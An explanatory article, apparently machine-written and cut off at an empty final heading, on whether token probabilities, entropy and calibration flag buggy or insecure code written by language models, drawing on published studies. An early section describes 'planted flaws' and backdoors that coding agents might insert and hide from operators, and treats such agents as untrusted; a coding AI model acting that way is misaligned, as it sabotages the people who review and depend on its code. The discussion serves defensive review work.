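# Do language models write insecure or subtly wrong code with high confidence?

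## What a model's confidence in its code means and how it is measured

A large language model writes a program as a string of tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, an operator or a bracket. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then adds one of them to the program. These probabilities can be saved with almost no extra computation, and they look like a measure of confidence, with 0.99 on one token and 0.4 on another. Researchers have asked whether low probabilities mark the places where the code is wrong, and whether high ones indicate that it is sound.

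The question matters in practice because models now write more code than people can read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, changes to the company's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, a pace that makes manual line-by-line review "incredibly difficult if not impossible". Developers outside AI companies also report strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. The developers said AI-assisted code had added to their reviewing burden, and those who used AI to help with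 reviews had no less trouble keeping up.

Reviewers who must skip most lines of generated code need a way to choose which to read. Token probabilities would be a convenient guide because the model already computes them, they require no test suite, and each applies to a specific place in the code. But models often generate wrong code with high confidence. How often this happens, and for which kinds of error, depends on the definitions of "wrong" and "confident".

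### Bugs, vulnerabilities and planted flaws

A functional bug makes a program do something other than what its user asked for. Ordinary tests can catch it if someone has written the right one. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and it often occurs in a program that passes all its ordinary tests. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to hash a user's password, which means turning it into a scrambled value for storage. The model calls the standard function SHA-256 but leaves out the salt, a random value that stops attackers from using precomputed tables of common passwords. The code still runs and returns the expected value. A program is working but insecure if it passes every functional test and fails at least one security test.

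A planted flaw is a bug or vulnerability that a model writes because someone trained or told it to, or because it has some goal of its own. The flawed code can be identical to code with an honest mistake and differ only in its cause. Some planted flaws depend on a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model learned in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Planted flaws worry people most in coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools for opening and editing files, running tests, reading the errors and submitting changes, often with nobody watching each step. Operators treat an agent as untrusted when they cannot rule out that it is working against them. They then design their checks assuming it may plant flaws and try to hide them, even if it has never done so.

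### Probability, entropy and perplexity on one line of code

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that admits anyone aged 18 or over, and the model writes `if age > 18:`. The line has a functional bug, because it turns away people who are exactly 18. Here is the line split into five tokens, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
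| `if` | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| `age` | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.199 |
| `>` | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.856 |
| `18` | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.199 |
| `:` | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.056 |

The token probability $p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$ is the probability of token $t_i$ given the prompt $x$ and all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole line is the product of its five token probabilities, about 0.40. If the model sampled from these probabilities many times from the same starting point, about 40% of its attempts would match the line exactly.

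Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the log-probability, $\ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$, and add. The five log-probabilities sum to −0.911. Dividing by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives what Rahman and colleagues call generation uncertainty:

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

For this line, $U = 0.911/5 \approx 0.18$. Perplexity is the exponential of $U$, so here it is $e^{U} \approx 1.20$. On average, the model's uncertainty at each token was about the same as in a choice among 1.2 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean no uncertainty about any token in the line.

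Entropy takes in the alternatives as well as the token that the model chose:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, t_{<i}) \ln p(v \mid x, t_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. Say that at the third position the model gave `>` a probability of 0.50, `>=` 0.45 and `<` 0.05. The entropy is then 0.86 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 1.23 bits with logarithms to base 2. (The other entropies in the table assume a single rival token at each position.) Now keep `>` at 0.50 but spread the other half evenly over fifty tokens. The token probability has not moved, yet the entropy climbs to 2.65 nats. The low figure fits a model torn between two operators, only one of which is right, and the high figure a model with dozens of options open. A reviewer might well care more about the first situation, though its entropy is lower.

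Outside researchers often have to approximate entropy because some vendors release log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025, *Certain but not Probable?*). Grouping all the remaining tokens into one "other" token makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

All of these quantities measure how predictable a piece of text is. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* that the model assigns probabilities to individual writing decisions, while correctness depends on how the completed program behaves when run. The age rule enters the formulas only through the prompt $x$, so if most of the code a model has learned from uses `> 18` in similar places, the wrong operator can easily be more probable than the correct one.

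### Which line is more confident?

A reviewer wants one number per line or function, and has to decide how to combine the token probabilities. For example, the next line of the same function, `return True`, is correct, and its two tokens might each have a probability of 0.70.

| Measure | `if age > 18:` | `return True` | Less confident line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.91 | −0.71 | `if age > 18:` |
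| Mean log-probability | −0.18 | −0.36 | `return True` |
| Minimum token probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | `if age > 18:` |

A reviewer who reads only the lowest-scoring line would read the buggy one if lines are scored by the sum or the minimum, and the sound one if they are scored by the mean. But the sum penalises length, because each additional token can only lower it. If the line break after `return True` is counted as a third token, also with probability 0.70, that line's sum drops to −1.07. The sum and the mean then both give the sound line the lowest score, and only the minimum picks out the buggy one.

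The argument for looking at extremes is that one wrong operator can break a whole program, whereas an English sentence with a wrong word can usually still be understood. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this token fragility and argues that an average over the full output dilutes the few tokens that determine whether a program works. It proposes averaging only the $K$ highest entropies. With $K = 2$, the buggy line scores 0.59 nats, against 0.33 for the mean over all five positions. But a minimum or maximum depends on very little text, and in a real function the least probable token may well be the start of a variable name, where any of twenty choices would work.

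Papers calculate the mean token probability in different ways. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) averages the raw probabilities, which gives 0.86 for the buggy line. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean, the inverse of perplexity, which gives 0.83. The gap is small here but widens when one token is very improbable, because that token pulls the geometric mean towards zero but barely lowers the arithmetic mean.

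### Four things that go by the name of confidence

Token probabilities are one of the signals that researchers call confidence. Measuring them requires access to the model's output distribution, but the model only has to generate the code once.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. The researcher gives the model the same prompt several times, for example ten, with some randomness in its output, and counts how many of the programs match. Deciding what counts as a match is hard. For whole-number ages, `age >= 18` and `age > 17` are different text with the same behaviour, while `age >= 18` and `age > 18` look nearly alike but behave differently. Bouchard and colleagues therefore measure agreement by asking a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. Generating ten samples takes ten times as much computation as writing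 the program once. The method also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time receives the highest score.

Another approach is to show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model gives to the token "True", written P(True). Bouchard and colleagues credit the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The format affects the measurement because a model may split its probability among "True", "true" and other spellings. To handle this, one variant from Spiess and colleagues counts only the probability on "True" and "False" and takes the share on "True". P(True) is still a token probability, but the token answers a question about correctness instead of being part of the code, as `>` was.

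Finally, the model can state its confidence as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a model a question with its proposed answer and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), the model writes its program and then a line giving its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the code will pass all tests. Sometimes the model gives no usable number, and the researchers have to treat the value as missing. A stated score of 95 is itself generated text, and the model may have assigned that text a high or low probability.

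The four kinds of confidence can differ for a single program. When a task has hundreds of equally good solutions, the model gives any one of them a low probability, yet all ten samples may behave identically and the model may state a confidence of 99. Claims that a model "knows" its code is bad, or is "sure" that it is good, therefore mean little until the reader knows which kind was measured.

### The writer's probability and a reader's probability

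The example so far has used probabilities from the generator, the model that wrote the line. Any other model can score the same line. The researcher feeds it the finished text and reads off the probability it assigns to each token in turn, without having it generate anything. Machine-learning papers call this teacher forcing. A model that reads finished code to judge it is an auditor.

The two numbers measure different things because they depend on different preceding text. The generator's probability for `>` depends on the request and the code up to that point. An auditor might also have an instruction to look for security holes, and perhaps the complete program. In Rahman and colleagues' method, the auditor is given the finished code and a request to review it, and each token's score is the auditor's probability of copying that token unchanged. The same model can be both generator and auditor,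 but its probabilities will still change because the preceding text has changed.

When a model reasons at length before writing code, the probabilities it assigns to the code's tokens depend on that reasoning. Someone who later scores the code with the same model but leaves out the reasoning will not recover the original probabilities. But an operator can score code from any source, including a vendor that releases no log-probabilities, and does not have to rely on figures that an untrusted agent produced about its own work.

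### Calibration and ranking

There are two ways for a confidence score to be good, and they are largely independent. Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed frequency. Spiess and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts: a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

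$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A Brier score $B$ is hard to interpret alone, so Spiess and colleagues compare it with $B_{\text{ref}} = r(1-r)$, the score of an unskilled forecaster who always gives the overall pass rate $r$. The skill score, $1 - B/B_{\text{ref}}$, is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the pass rate, and negative for worse ones. They note that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

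Ranking is a model's ability to give flawed programs lower confidence than sound ones, whatever the confidence values themselves are. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the share of such bets won. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ties count as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies.

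Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish passing programs from failing ones. If three of five programs pass their tests, a score that gives all five a confidence of 0.60 is calibrated, but it doesn't show which ones pass. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this example to make the same point. Another score might give the passing programs 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the failing ones 0.96 and 0.95. It ranks every passing program above every failing one, but it is overconfident because its average is 0.97 and only 60% of the programs pass.

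| | Constant score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Skill score | 0 | −0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which programs to review. The inflated score greatly overstates the quality of the code, with an average confidence of 0.97 against a pass rate of 0.60, but a reviewer who started with the lowest-scored programs would open the two broken ones first. The inflated score is also easier to fix. Given enough programs with known test results, a fitted curve can map 0.99 and 0.95 to more realistic values without changing their order, which leaves AUROC unchanged. A curve like this can't make the constant score useful for choosing programs, because every program would still get the same value.

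There is no reason to expect sequence probabilities to be calibrated. The 0.40 for `if age > 18:` is the probability of that exact string, which doesn't imply that 40% of such lines should be right. A flawless program of 500 tokens, with a geometric mean probability of 0.98 per token, has a total probability of about one in 24,000. The raw total is therefore useless as an estimate of correctness, though it might still rank programs of similar length.

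A team with a fixed number of hours for code review needs only a good ranking, since it can start with the programs the model is least confident in and continue until time runs out. If the team wants to merge some changes unread, it also needs calibration, because it has to know how often code above its confidence threshold fails.

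## What theory says token probabilities can and cannot reveal

A language model is first, and for the longest stage of its training, trained to predict text that people wrote. For each training document $x$, it receives a penalty of $-\ln \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gave to that document. The penalty does not depend on whether any code in the document is safe. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

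### Common habits get high probabilities

Suppose a user asks for a function that stores passwords, and 70% of the comparable code in the training data hashes them without a salt, while the rest uses one. A perfectly trained model gives the unsalted version a probability of 0.7. The log-probability is −0.36 for the unsalted version and −1.20 for the salted one, so a reviewer who starts with the least probable code will check the safe version first.

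Generation can widen the gap. Developers often sample at a temperature $T$ below 1, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.2$ the exponent is 5. Since $0.7^5 = 0.1681$ and $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, the unsalted version's share becomes $0.1681/0.1705$, or about 98.6%. A habit found in 70% of human code turns up in nearly all of the model's. It doesn't even need a majority. If 40% of programmers skip the salt and the other 60% split evenly among three safe functions, the same temperature gives the unsalted version 91%. (These sums treat the choice as a single token, which is a simplification.)

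*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex, one of the first large code models, warned that the model could pick up "bad habits" from insecure training data. In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues traced one insecure pattern across GitHub. A short file server snippet, in circulation since about 2010, joins the path a visitor requests to the path of the public folder and never checks that the result is still inside that folder. A visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` can therefore read a system file. The researchers confirmed the flaw by attacking copies of the software from 1,756 projects. They also found that popular chatbots reproduced it, even when asked for secure code.

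*Broken by Default* (2026) offers the same explanation for a common flaw in C programs, which compute how much memory to request without checking whether the number has overflowed. Most C code online lacks the check. Telling models to write secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on the memory tasks. This fits the frequency argument, although the link to training data remains a hypothesis.

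Other results show that models are not pure imitators. An imitator should continue insecure code with more insecure code, but *SoK* (2025) found little sign of this. It gave six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 real functions. Seeing the vulnerable version raised the rate at which they reproduced the flaw by just 1.0% to 5.5%, which could be chance. Finished chat models also don't preserve the frequencies in their training text. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin, both answered "heads" every time with a probability near 1.0, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. People may write "heads" more often than "tails", but surely not almost every time. The 0.7 in the password example is therefore a prediction about an ideal model that has been through only its first stage of training, and a commercial model's probability could be much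 higher or lower.

Confidence may also depend on how familiar a model is with a programming language. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same seven graphics-processor operations in six representations. Entropy was highest in TVM IR, a compiler's internal language, and among the lowest in Nvidia's CUDA. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

### Generation filters out the improbable errors

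Researchers can test whether a model gives a human-written bug a lower probability than the fix. A model that passes this test may not do the same for bugs it writes itself.

In the earlier age check, the model gave `>` a probability of 0.50, `>=` 0.45 and `<` 0.05. Only `>=` is right. If a person typed `<` by mistake, its low probability would stand out. But when the model writes the line itself, it chooses `>` ten times as often as `<`, and 100,000 times as often at a temperature of 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 therefore almost eliminates the mistake that a low probability would have exposed, while raising the share of samples with the more plausible mistake, `>`, from 50% to 63%.

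*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives definitions that make precise the difference between scoring human bugs and checking generated code. A model's log loss is the average surprise, $-\ln \hat{p}(Y)$, over text $Y$ that people wrote. Its entropy is the same average over text the model generated. Scoring human bugs uses samples from the human distribution, as log loss does, while checking generated code uses samples from the model's distribution, as entropy does.

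Their measurements complicate the argument, though. Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, gave lower probabilities on average to their own text than to human text, so entropy exceeded log loss. Entropy also kept growing as the text got longer. The proposed explanation is derailment, in which the model samples a rare token that makes everything after it less predictable. In such a case, low probabilities could be a sign of trouble. On programming-contest problems, the excess of entropy over log loss shrank as models got larger. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses) also reduced entropy, and in the largest tuned models it fell below the log loss. The selection argument is therefore strongest for the kind of model people use to write code.

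### A ceiling on what confident code can reveal

Rahman and colleagues state a formal limit. Let $\beta(P)$ be any property of the finished program $P$, such as whether it passes its security tests. Let $W$ be a window of tokens, such as one statement, and let $u_0$ be the prompt and all the code before it. Their Proposition 2.2 is, in slightly simplified notation:

$$I(\beta(P); W \mid u_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in W} H_t \;\middle|\; u_0\right]$$

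The left side is the mutual information, the average amount by which reading $W$ reduces uncertainty about $\beta(P)$. The right side is the summed entropy of the tokens in the window, averaged over what the model might write there.

The proof is short. By definition,

$$I(\beta(P); W \mid u_0) = H(W \mid u_0) - H(W \mid \beta(P), u_0)$$

The subtracted entropy cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most $H(W \mid u_0)$. The right-hand side is $H(W \mid u_0)$ expanded by the chain rule into the entropy of the first token plus the expected entropy of each later token in the window given the tokens before it.

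Ten tokens with an entropy of 0.005 nats each can reveal at most 0.05 nats of information, while settling a question with even odds takes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If each token has only one alternative, an entropy of 0.005 nats means the likelier token has a probability of about 0.9994, and all ten likelier tokens appear together in about 99.4% of samples. Because the ten tokens are almost always the same, they cannot separate the samples that turn out secure from those that don't.

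The bound only concerns differences among programs that one model might write from one starting point. If a model leaves out the salt every time it gets a certain prompt, the entropy is zero and so is the mutual information, yet any security engineer can see the flaw. Rahman and colleagues conclude that near-zero-entropy code reveals almost nothing about security "to any function of the generator's own token distribution". That follows for a fixed starting point but not for comparisons across tasks, because the prompt and the earlier code can be informative too. If a model happened to be most confident on exactly the tasks where it writes the worst code, its confidence would predict vulnerabilities very well without violating the bound. Only tests on many tasks can show whether anything like this happens.

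Rahman and colleagues also say the bound does not apply to an auditor, because an auditor reads finished code. That is right for comparisons across tasks. But with the starting point fixed, an auditor given only the same ten tokens could also gain at most 0.05 nats of information about the program. The auditor's advantage is that it can recognise a flaw the generator repeats every time.

### Missing checks and harmless surprises

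Nearly every token in the flawed file server would also appear in a safe one. The safe server has an extra check, and a check the model never wrote has no token probabilities. Rahman and colleagues regard such omissions as the dominant kind of vulnerability in generated code.

An omission can still lower the probability of the next token the model writes. If the model gave a 30% chance to starting a check after the two paths were joined, the token it wrote there instead can have a probability of at most 70%. But if it gave the check only a 2% chance, that token can reach 98%, which is as high as many tokens in sound code. The effect is also smaller when a check could go in several places. A 10% chance at each of three positions gives a 27% chance of a check somewhere, while the token written at each position can still have a probability of 90%.

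A harmless choice can have a much lower probability than a bug. A variable name picked from twenty equally good and equally likely ones has a log-probability of −3.0, compared with −0.69 for the wrong operator in the age check. The same problem occurs in ordinary language. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", which splits the probability between two correct answers. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the highest-entropy tokens in models' written reasoning were mostly common terms such as "times" and formatting such as line breaks. *Code Is More Than Text* warns that a single spike in a program's entropy may be noise.

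Entropy still partly reflects a token's role in the text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. Fragments of source code were among the most predictable tokens, and words that mark a shift in an argument, such as "however", were among the least. In two hardware designs, *EARL* (2025) found higher entropy at words that control the logic, such as `if`, and almost none at pure syntax, such as `endmodule`.

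*AdaDec* (2025) comes closer to testing for errors. It fed nine open models the reference solutions to 164 programming problems and found that the reference token tended to rank lower among a model's candidates where entropy was higher. But a token that differs from the reference may be just as good, such as a different variable name. High entropy therefore suggests that the model had several plausible options, which is some help to a reviewer but doesn't show whether the model chose badly.

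### What later training does to confidence

Pretraining, the stage of learning from human text, tends to produce calibrated models. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why by considering a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its average penalty by moving some probability away from its top answers to those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty, then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

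The confidence measure is agreement among 50 sampled answers, grouped by meaning. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning at length. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Among three versions of the same Mistral model, the base version and the one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

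Calibration on trivia works because the answer people write most often is usually right, but the most common way to write the password function is insecure. If 70% of programmers use an unsalted hash, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated about what programmers write, but that probability doesn't measure whether the code is secure.

Nor does calibration prevent errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated base model will make some mistakes even if its training data contain none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid when its probability exceeds a threshold, and test it on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate, the share of errors in the model's own output satisfies

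$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the possible valid texts and errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. When errors vastly outnumber valid texts and $\delta$ is small, a model that cannot recognise invalid answers must produce them. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

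Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a software fix either passes its unit tests or fails. Under such grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while an abstention scores 0. They propose announcing a threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than 90% chance of being right.

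This explains why models give wrong answers without hedging, but it doesn't show that the wrong tokens have high probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that its probabilities were spread widely. A check on token probabilities might well catch an error like that. The unsalted hash is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out", where the model copies an error that was common in its training data.

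Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities most directly. Usually, for mathematics and code, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap, though a narrower gap need not mean a worse ranking, since the spread of scores may also shrink. Scores on a coding benchmark improved as entropy fell, so a model can get better at programming while its confidence becomes less informative.

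*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) traces the fall in entropy mainly to high-reward examples. Developers can limit this side effect. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning drove a small model's entropy almost to zero and left an expected calibration error of 0.210, while a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point had an error of 0.125. Jin and colleagues added a term to the training objective to hold entropy near its original level, and the model did better on a mathematics competition than one trained without it. The relative uncertainty of different positions also changes less than the overall level. Wang and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, more than 86% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the base model. A ranking of positions within one program could therefore stay much the same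 even when training makes calibration much worse.

Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two open models and found that tuning can make a model more certain of failing programs without consistently making those programs easier to distinguish from passing ones. Rewards based on unit tests would not obviously correct insecure coding, because the salted and unsalted hashes both pass the tests and receive the same reward.

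## Are known bugs and vulnerabilities less probable than their fixes?

Version histories contain thousands of bugs along with their fixes. Researchers can take the code from just before and just after a fix and compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions. People wrote most of this code, and the method is older than large language models.

### Buggy lines are slightly more surprising

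In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects, which they identified by words such as "bug" or "fault" in the commit message. They treated every line a fix deleted as buggy and every line it added as fixed. Their n-gram model estimates a token's probability from how often it followed the same few tokens in other code. They trained it on other files from the same project and added a cache of patterns from the current file. They define a line's entropy as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, the same formula as $U$ but in bits.

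When a fix deleted at most two lines, those lines scored 1.67 to 1.80 bits higher than lines that no fix had touched. A typical token on a buggy line was therefore about 0.3 times as probable as one on an untouched line. The effect size (the difference in averages divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.56. When Ray and colleagues included fixes of up to 30 deleted lines, the gap shrank to about 0.8 bits and the effect size to 0.26, perhaps because large fixes also change ordinary lines near the error. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.57.

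Some fixes lowered the score a lot. In the networking library Netty, a developer had called `setSuccess` in a file that had already used `trySuccess` three times. Switching to `trySuccess` cut the score from 5.96 bits to 1.34. In the search engine Lucene, one line created a directory without checking that the operation had worked, and adding the check cut the score from 9.21 bits to 5.34. So a missing check can raise the score if programmers usually write one at that point. But in another case, a developer copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` from elsewhere and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line looked familiar and scored low, and correcting it raised the score by 5.75 bits.

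To test whether the difference in average scores could help a reviewer find bugs, Ray and colleagues calculated how many bugs someone would find by reading the highest-scoring lines first. For a reviewer who reads 5% of the code, the raw scores were only 17% better than a random order, because a method declaration full of new names scores high whether or not it is wrong, while the start of a `for` loop nearly always scores low. Comparing each line only with lines of the same type, and giving more weight to types with a history of bugs, made the scores more than twice as good as a random order. The adjusted scores performed about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two tools that search code for known error patterns without running it. Using the scores to order the tools' warnings worked better than using the tools alone.

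The comparison with bug finders thus used a score that includes past bugs as well as probabilities. Buggy lines were rare, at about one for every 660 unchanged lines. A list with twice the usual density of bugs would still contain more than 300 sound lines for each buggy one.

Neural models have been little better than n-gram models at picking out buggy lines. *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lanchantin and Gao, 2018) repeated the test on one of the ten projects with a network that reads code character by character. Average entropy was 1.650 on buggy lines and 1.593 on others, and the AUROC was only slightly above the n-gram model's. *CODEBERT-NT* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) used cleaner data from 40 Java projects, in which people had manually separated each fix from unrelated edits. The study hid one token at a time and had CodeBERT, a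 model trained on more than six million projects, predict it from the code on both sides. CodeBERT's predictions ranked buggy lines better than chance or a ranking by complexity, but only about as well as n-gram models trained on the project itself. Much of the signal may therefore come from code that departs from a project's usual patterns, which a small model trained on that project can learn.

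### Using surprise to locate a bug

Flagging tokens with low raw probability also catches harmless choices, such as one variable name out of twenty equally good ones. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, avoided this by subtracting each token's probability from that of the model's most likely token. In the earlier age check, a `<` typed by a person would score 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, while any of the twenty variable names would score zero. But `>` would also score zero because it is the model's first choice, even though it is wrong.

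Dinh and colleagues had models complete programs whose first part contained a bug. In one set of problems, they had replaced an operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`. In the other, they used real errors from people's rejected programming contest entries. They then picked the line with the highest score, had a second model rewrite it, and let the first model continue. The table shows what share of the programs by CodeGen-2B, a code model with two billion parameters, passed their tests.

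| Code given to the model | Swapped operators | Contest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Buggy first part | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Buggy first part, suspect line rewritten | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| First part deleted | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Rewriting the suspect line recovered about 42% of the lost performance on swapped operators but only 9% on contest errors, where deleting the code altogether worked better. The pass rates depend on both finding the line and repairing it, so we can't tell from them which step failed. Still, a randomly flipped operator is likely to look odd, whereas contestants who submitted buggy code presumably thought it looked right.

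*FLAG* (Ahmad, Tan and colleagues, 2023) also treats bugs as outliers. A model regenerates each line of a file, and the tool marks lines that differ notably from the model's version, using the model's confidence as one of several clues. The tool identified 101 of 121 known defects while narrowing the search to 12–17% of the code.

### Models also reproduce old bugs

Given the code leading up to a known bug, language models can be more likely to write the bug than its fix. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested nine models on 16,899 Java bugs, each confined to a single statement. They gave each model the code before the bug, let it continue for 64 tokens, and looked for the old bug or its known fix in the output. The largest Codex model wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, almost two to one. CodeGen-16B had the lowest ratio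 of bugs to fixes, at 1.30.

Jesse and colleagues found that Codex's completions had about the same log-probability whether they matched a bug or a fix. This doesn't contradict Ray and colleagues, who scored text that people had written. Codex generated the completions itself, and a model mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability.

In the remaining 10,180 cases, Codex wrote something that matched neither the known bug nor its fix, and these completions had lower probabilities. The researchers read a sample of 401 and judged about 90% to be wrong. A low probability therefore had some value as a general warning of failure, even though it did not separate the known bugs from their fixes.

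The two-to-one ratio doesn't measure how often Codex writes bugs, because every test began at a place where a person had already made a mistake, and such places are probably more error-prone than average. The ratio also depends on the prompt. When Jesse and colleagues inserted a machine-written comment describing the fixed code, the largest Codex model produced the bug 5,329 times and the fix 5,149 times. With a comment based on the buggy code, it produced about 1.56 bugs per fix, still fewer than with no comment.

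Bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer in the original projects. Developers had made a median of 265 changes before fixing them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. Perhaps errors to which a model assigns high probability also look natural to people, though the data don't test that explanation.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-4o. Each model completed the next line at 546 places where Java projects had once contained a bug. On average, a model produced 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and the rest resembled neither version. But Guo and colleagues classified the lines without running them, by whether the text was closer to the fix or to the old bug. Those two are often nearly identical, so a line that matched neither exactly could be classified either way almost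 by chance. Fixes had a modest lead among the exact matches, with a total of 495 against 415 bugs.

The paper reports that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although the counts in its results table give 39.8%. For GPT-4o, the figure was 82.61%. Memorisation is a likely reason, because the bugs come from a public collection that researchers have used for years. On programs with bugs dating from October 2021 to September 2023, which GPT-4o was less likely to have memorised, only about 21% of its buggy lines were exact copies. The shares of correct and buggy lines remained close, at 28.5% and 29.9%.

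Guo and colleagues tested a form of agreement between completions but did not measure probabilities. They generated completions at several temperatures and kept the one most similar to the others. About half of the lines they could classify were still buggy, so choosing a completion this way was no safer than using a single attempt.

### A 92% bias that depends on length

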